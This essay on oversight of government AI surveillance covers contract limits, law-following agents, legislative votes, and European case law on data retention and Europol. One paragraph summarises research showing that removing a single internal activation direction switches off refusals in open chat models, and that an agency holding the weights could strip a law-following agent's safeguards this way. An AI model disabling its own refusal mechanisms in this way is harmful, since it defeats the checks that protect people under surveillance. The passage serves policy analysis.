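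Under this test, a developer that carefully removes personal data from a general-purpose model's training set makes the model anonymous. A government can then demand the weights without having to comply with the GDPR, even though removing the data doesn't make the model any worse at reading intercepted email.

### Limits written into contracts

Some proposals would regulate the capability directly. Anthropic instead used a contract, which needs no legislation and can cover uses that are lawful but harmful. The dispute exposed weaknesses in this approach. A supplier cannot tell when a customer breaks the agreement if it cannot see how the customer uses the model. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract and generally cannot enforce it. A government can also turn to another supplier, and Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

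If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, American suppliers also risk being excluded from defence work by openly enforcing a restriction. Henderson objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. CCIA's members have an interest in the outcome because they sell to the government, but the concern is fair.

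The Pentagon objects to contractual limits on democratic grounds, arguing that a company's executives should not decide which lawful powers an elected government may use, and that different executives might block something the public wants. This objection is weaker when the government itself proposes the limits. Its standard contract terms could ban analysing purchased data about its own citizens and give an independent inspector access to the logs. A later government could remove the ban, but it would have to change a published document.

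### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents, especially those that work for governments, to refuse orders that break important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Human officials can refuse illegal orders, and fear of refusal or exposure discourages superiors from giving them. If AI agents that obey every order replace those officials, this check disappears. A law could therefore require government agencies to use only AI agents that have passed tests for refusing illegal orders.

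An AI agent that follows the law would do little to limit government use of purchased data in the United States, because it would analyse the data as long as the law allowed it. It would do more in Europe, where police have to show strict necessity before they use biometric data. Even there, an agent may not have the facts it needs to judge whether a request is lawful. A request to summarise one person's movements can be lawful, and the agent may have no information that other copies of it have received the same request about 100,000 other people.

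It is also unclear whose interpretation of the law the agent should follow. If it always accepts the government's legal advice, a secret memo can authorise anything. If it relies on its own judgment, it can block an operation that a court would have approved, which is close to what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. Both problems would be reduced if the agent refused only clear violations and had to report doubtful cases to an inspector.

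The technical problem is hardest when the government has the model's weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues showed that erasing one pattern in a model's internal activity switched off refusals in 13 open chat models, with little effect on their other abilities. A government with competent engineers could do something similar to an AI agent designed to follow the law. The safeguard would then depend on someone outside the agency checking which version the agency runs.

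### A vote before deployment

A legislature could also require agencies to get its approval before deploying AI above some threshold, such as a system that links several government databases or analyses records on a large part of the population. Since 2019, San Francisco has required city departments to get the Board of Supervisors' approval before acquiring surveillance technology. Germany's constitutional court already expects parliaments to set the basic limits on police data mining. Hegseth set the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy in a memo, and Congress never voted on whether the military should analyse purchased records with AI.

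Agencies would object that legislatures move too slowly for models that change every few months, and that adversaries would learn from a public debate what to avoid. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters accepted the objection about speed and let police use new tools for up to a year before seeking approval. A legislature could avoid much of the delay by approving a use, such as screening purchased location data for signs of espionage, and letting the agency choose the model. A committee with security clearance could examine the technical details. The agency would need a new vote to change what the system does or whose data it covers.

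Legislators may also approve too much. Congress renewed Section 702 several times before it lapsed in 2026, and a governing party that wants to watch its opponents will often have the votes. An expiry date on each approval would at least force a new majority to decide whether to renew it. A simple majority vote would still be weak protection, so a legislature that took this danger seriously would require some opposition votes for any system that covers its own citizens.

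## What happens after the courts rule

Courts usually rule on a surveillance system years after an agency starts using it, whereas a legislature can vote on it beforehand. The effect of a ruling depends on who has to act on it. An EU law or Commission decision loses its force as soon as the Court of Justice annuls it. When the Court instead answers a question from a national judge, that country's government still has to rewrite its statute, and governments with similar statutes can wait until somebody sues them. A state that loses at the European Court of Human Rights reports to the Committee of Ministers, which represents all 46 Council of Europe governments and checks what the state has changed.

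### Where governments and companies changed course

The cases on data transfers had the clearest results. The loss of Safe Harbour and then Privacy Shield led the American government to limit its agencies' surveillance by executive order and to set up a review court for foreigners. The court has weaknesses, but it can issue binding orders to the agencies.

National judges also used the 2014 ruling on data retention against their own governments. In 2017 Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, surveyed 25 member states and found that five (Austria, the Netherlands, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia) no longer had a retention duty because their higher courts had struck it down, according to EDRi. These rulings worked partly because private companies had to act on them. A phone company saves money when it stops storing records, and a company that transfers data unlawfully risks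 a fine.

Britain's response to *Big Brother Watch* is harder to judge. Parliament had already replaced the old interception act in 2016, so a judicial commissioner was approving bulk warrants by the time the Strasbourg court ruled in 2021. The pending lawsuits may have contributed to that reform, but so did the Snowden disclosures and several official reviews. The judgment itself led to a narrower change in 2023, when the government amended the 2016 act so that analysts need independent approval before they search bulk material for journalists' sources or confidential material. A year later Parliament loosened another part of the act by creating a lighter regime for bulk datasets in which people can expect little or no privacy. The agencies had wanted this partly to train machine learning models on such data.

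### How general retention survived

The French government lost at the EU Court of Justice in *La Quadrature du Net* but kept most of what it wanted. The case went back to the Conseil d'État, where the government argued that the Court had exceeded its powers and that French judges should disregard the ruling. The Conseil d'État refused, and on 21 April 2021 it annulled parts of the French rules. But it also found the threat to France serious enough to justify storing everyone's records, provided the government regularly reassessed the threat. Since October 2021, the prime minister has ordered companies to keep the records for a year at a time.

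The Conseil d'État also let police who were investigating serious crime reach the same records through expedited retention orders. A year later, in the Dwyer case, the Court of Justice ruled that police could not use records stored for national security in this way. Although Dwyer won that case, the Irish Supreme Court upheld his murder conviction in 2024, because EU law largely lets national courts decide whether to exclude unlawfully obtained evidence.

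The 2021 decision did strengthen French oversight. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Association confraternelle de la presse judiciaire c. France* (2024), the Conseil d'État objected that the prime minister could ignore the oversight commission, the CNCTR, when it advised against a surveillance measure. Under a law of July 2021, the commission must now refer any such case to the Conseil d'État, which has 24 hours to rule. The intelligence service must wait for the ruling unless the prime minister invokes a justified emergency. He can't do so for certain techniques, or for any technique if the target is a journalist, lawyer, judge or member of parliament.

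Denmark and Ireland passed comparable retention laws in 2022. Denmark's justice minister issues the yearly order, while in Ireland a High Court judge makes it at the minister's request. Such orders can be lawful under the 2020 judgments if the threat is real, but the Court described them as an exceptional measure, and some governments now use them every year.

Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled two data retention laws after the Luxembourg rulings of 2014 and 2020, and parliament passed a third in 2022. The new law is partly justified as a way to help companies detect fraud and malicious use of their networks, a purpose that was not central to the earlier disputes. Belgian judges have asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether a state may make operators keep certain data on all their users for this purpose, according to the Court's *Hearing* (2026). If the answer is yes, companies could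 again store records on the whole population, and people's protection would depend on whether the police could access those records later.

Two Eurojust surveys allow a rough comparison across the EU. In the 2017 survey, none of the countries that still required retention limited it to particular people or places. The questionnaire went out only three months after the Court's judgment of December 2016, so the answers are weak evidence of that ruling's effect, but the 2014 ruling was already three years old. Eurojust's *The effect of Court of Justice of the European Union case-law* (2024), based on answers from all 27 states, found that many had changed their laws in recent years or were reviewing them to try to meet the Court's requirements.

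The respondents belong to a network of cybercrime prosecutors and judges. They know the statutes well, but they also use the data, and neither survey measured what agencies do in practice. EDRi and other campaign groups read the evidence more harshly. In a joint response to the Commission, they concluded that most member states break EU law on data retention, and asked the Commission to bring proceedings against them. Italy is a leading example of a persistent mismatch between the case law and national legislation, according to Verfassungsblog (2024).

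Government resistance may also have changed the case law. EDRi argues that Advocate General Szpunar was ready to adapt the doctrine in the French anti-piracy case because states had refused to apply it for more than a decade. The Court instead cited the risk that online offenders would go unpunished, which would be a good reason even if no government had resisted. Still, governments that ignored the strict rule have since seen it relaxed, so they have little incentive to obey what remains of it.

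### Europol and the deletion order

Europol, the EU's police agency, analyses data that national forces send it. It may process data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects, victims and witnesses. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, found that Europol was keeping large datasets without establishing who was in them. In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to categorise or delete the data, giving it a year for the data it already held and six months for each new dataset. Europol objected that complex investigations often take longer.

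In June 2022 the European Parliament and the Council amended Europol's founding regulation. Two transitional provisions, Articles 74a and 74b, allowed the agency to keep processing data it already held, under certain conditions. The EDPS complained that the provisions retroactively legalised the processing of data on people "with no established link to criminal activity", as Agence Europe reported. The amended regulation also allowed Europol to use personal data to develop and train algorithms.

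The EDPS sued that September. A year later the General Court dismissed the action as inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *Protection of personal data, General Court of EU dismisses as inadmissible*. On 17 November 2026 the Court of Justice ruled against the EDPS on appeal, in *EDPS v Parliament and Council*. According to Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, the judges pointed out that the EDPS is not a constitutional body of the EU and has a limited mandate. It therefore had to show that the amendment directly affected its own legal position, and the Court found that it had not formally lost any powers.

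The Court did not decide whether the amendment is lawful, or whether Europol's continued use of the data respects fundamental rights. Alexandersson (2026), writing for a Swedish campaign site in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, stresses both omissions and concludes that the ruling makes the EDPS meaningless. That goes too far, since the EDPS can still inspect Europol and order it to delete other data. The restriction on lawsuits also has a purpose, because a regulator that could challenge any law it disliked would have a role in lawmaking that the treaties do not give it.

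The outcome is still troubling because the bodies with an automatic right to challenge an EU law are the member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The Parliament and the Council had adopted this law, and the member states' governments sit in the Council. An ordinary person whose data is in the files has a weaker position and probably does not know that Europol has it. In March 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected an appeal by a claimant who wanted compensation for data that national authorities had sent to Europol. The heading of the judgment, *FF v European Union Agency for Criminal Justice Cooperation* (2026), indicates that one issue was whether the claimant had suffered any real damage. Two other people who sued Europol and Eurojust lost, but the judges ruled on the merits of their claims. Their lawyer, Justus Reisinger, told Courthouse News that a ruling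 on the merits made an appeal easier.

Europol may soon receive much more data. On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would oblige member states to supply one of Europol's services with any data relating to the crimes it covers. Europol could also exchange data with private companies about all those crimes, whereas the current rules cover terrorism, extremism and online child abuse. In *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, Bellaert (2026) notes that Europol still could not run its own investigations, but criticises the Commission for not closing existing gaps in accountability. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) describes the proposal as part of a wider plan for more AI in policing.

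### Why cases fail before the merits

Secrecy makes it hard for people to show that surveillance affects them. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups behind it could not prove that the government would intercept their communications. European courts accept such challenges more readily, but each route to them has its own requirement for bringing a case.

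| Route | Who can use it | What can stop the case |
|---|---|---|
| National court, with questions to the Court of Justice | Anyone with a claim under national law | The judge may decide the case without referring it |
| Direct challenge to an EU law | Member states and the main EU institutions; others only if the law affects them directly, and usually individually | A short deadline, and proof of that effect |
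| Damages claim against an EU agency | People who say the agency harmed them | Proof of actual damage |
| Application to the European Court of Human Rights | People who can claim to be victims, after using national remedies | A remedy the applicant did not use, or did not use fully |

The main Strasbourg challenge to France's 2015 intelligence law failed because applicants must use national remedies first. The law authorised the scanning algorithms and let agencies hack into computers and use devices that collect data from nearby phones, as Privacy International's *Association Confraternelle de la Judiciaire v France* explains. An association of court reporters and seven journalists applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 3 October 2015, the day the law took effect, and lawyers and their professional bodies followed within two months. None of the twelve applicants had first used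 the French complaints procedure.

Two other journalists, who covered the intelligence services for *Le Monde*, had used it. In November 2015 they asked the CNCTR to check whether anyone was unlawfully monitoring them. The commission replied three months later that it had made the necessary checks and that nothing illegal had happened. The Conseil d'État held a closed hearing, sent the journalists out of the room before its legal adviser presented her conclusions, and told them in October 2016 that their request called for no action. They never learned whether a service had monitored them. But they had not relied on the European Convention.

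On 10 December 2024 the European Court of Human Rights declared all fourteen applications inadmissible. It rejected the complaint that French remedies were inadequate, holding that the applicants had an effective remedy before the Conseil d'État and should have raised their complaints about privacy and freedom of expression there first. The judges were unanimous on the first twelve applications but split on those of the two *Le Monde* journalists, which a majority rejected. The French government had also argued that none of the applicants was a victim, partly because French law forbids the intelligence services to monitor journalists and lawyers on account of their work, but the court left that point open. It did not rule on whether the algorithms or the hacking powers comply with the Convention.

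The court had reasons to trust the French procedure. Claimants do not need proof that they were under surveillance. The judges on the special panel have security clearance, see the secret documents and can raise points that nobody has argued. They can cancel an authorisation and order the destruction of data. Of 35 countries in a comparative study, only France, Ireland, Serbia, Slovenia and the United Kingdom offer this kind of court review after the fact.

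By 2023 the panel had issued about forty decisions on surveillance techniques and had never found anything unlawful. The applicants said this showed that their case would have been hopeless. The court answered that the panel had not decided any cases when the first twelve applied, and that doubts about winning do not excuse people from trying. That is standard law, but it doesn't explain why the panel never found anything unlawful. The services may behave well, or the people who complain may rarely be the people under surveillance. Outsiders can't tell which, because the panel gives the same answer in both situations.

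A new applicant could avoid the same outcome. In March 2024 the Conseil d'État expressly held that the rules on connection data, including those on the algorithms, comply with the Convention. An applicant who loses there on Convention grounds can go to Strasbourg, but judging by earlier cases, a ruling might not come until the 2030s.

### From complaint to judgment

| Case | Complaint | Judgment | Years, roughly | Did judges rule on the main complaint? |
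|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Centrum för rättvisa*, on Swedish interception | 2008 | 2021 | 13 | Yes |
| *Roman Zakharov*, on Russian phone tapping | 2006 | 2015 | 9 | Yes |
| Challenge to France's 2015 law | 2015 | 2024 | 9 | No |
| *Big Brother Watch*, on British interception | 2013 | 2021 | 8 | Yes |
| *Privacy International*, on bulk hand-over | 2015 | 2020 | 5 | Yes |
| *Schrems II*, counted from the rewritten complaint | 2015 | 2020 | 5 | Yes |
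| *EDPS v Parliament and Council*, on Europol | 2022 | 2026 | 4 | No |
| *Schrems I* | 2013 | 2015 | 2 | Yes |

AI changes much faster than these cases move through the courts. When Big Brother Watch applied in 2013, software could search intercepted emails for particular words but could not write a useful summary of them. The judgment of May 2021 still described analysts doing the reading, and ChatGPT appeared eighteen months later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks the models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace continued, the length grew more than a hundredfold between the EDPS's lawsuit over Europol and the final judgment. An AI agent that searches databases and follows up what it finds needs some of the same skills as one that writes software.

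A slow judgment can still be useful. The Court of Justice's conditions for automated analysis do not depend on the kind of software, so lawyers can apply them to language models that did not exist in 2020. The facts of a case go out of date faster, because an agency that updates its AI model every few months could replace the system under challenge many times before a hearing. The agency also keeps collecting data in the meantime, and deleting the files cannot fully undo years of unlawful monitoring.

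### Checks that do not wait for a lawsuit

Prior authorisation deals with both slowness and secrecy, because the reviewer acts before the surveillance begins and can see the secret file. France's 24-hour procedure is a good example, but the Conseil d'État has to step in only if the CNCTR objects, and the person concerned has no chance to argue. Approvals can also be too broad or go out of date, and AI makes this worse. One approval of an algorithm can cover the analysis of everyone's records, and the agency may change the model soon afterwards. The approval would need to specify what the system may do and to lapse when that changes.

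Notifying people that they were under surveillance would let them sue when they otherwise would not know they could. French law does not provide for notification, and the European Court of Human Rights does not require it where anyone who suspects surveillance can bring a complaint. The court accepts that notification could reveal the intelligence services' methods and the identity of their agents. The French applicants objected that the services never notify people, even when doing so would no longer cause harm.

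A letter to everyone whose records an algorithm had scanned would be of little use, since the whole population would get one. Writing to people whom the software flagged and an officer then cleared would make more sense. They could ask a court why they were flagged, and the public could learn something about the error rate from the number of letters. An agency would object that officers also make mistakes, so a terrorist cleared in error would get a letter too. Delaying the letters by a few years would reduce that risk but not remove it.

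Technical audits have the best record of finding problems. The CNCTR has direct access to the collected data, the transcripts and the logs. It has found transcripts unrelated to the purpose of the surveillance, and missing records of how services had used the data. In 2019, 2022 and 2023 it found five cases in which services had transcribed material connected with the work of a protected profession, such as law or journalism. Over roughly the same period, the Conseil d'État's panel found nothing unlawful in the complaints it received. The auditors could choose what to examine, while the panel was mostly limited to the cases of people who suspected surveillance and complained.

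The EDPS also inspects systems without waiting for a complaint. In 2025 it audited large IT systems that Europol, the border agency Frontex and Eurojust use (EDPS, 2026). Besides checking the logs, an auditor of an AI system would have to run test queries on the version the agency uses, measure how often it flags innocent people, and see whether officers ever reject its suggestions.

Even a sound audit can achieve little if lawmakers then legalise what the auditor found. Parliament and the Council changed Europol's rules about five months after the EDPS had ordered Europol to delete data, and it took the EDPS four years to learn that it could not challenge the change. Lawmakers could add a clause to Europol's regulation saying that no amendment applies to data already under a deletion order. A later majority could repeal that clause, but it would have to do so openly.
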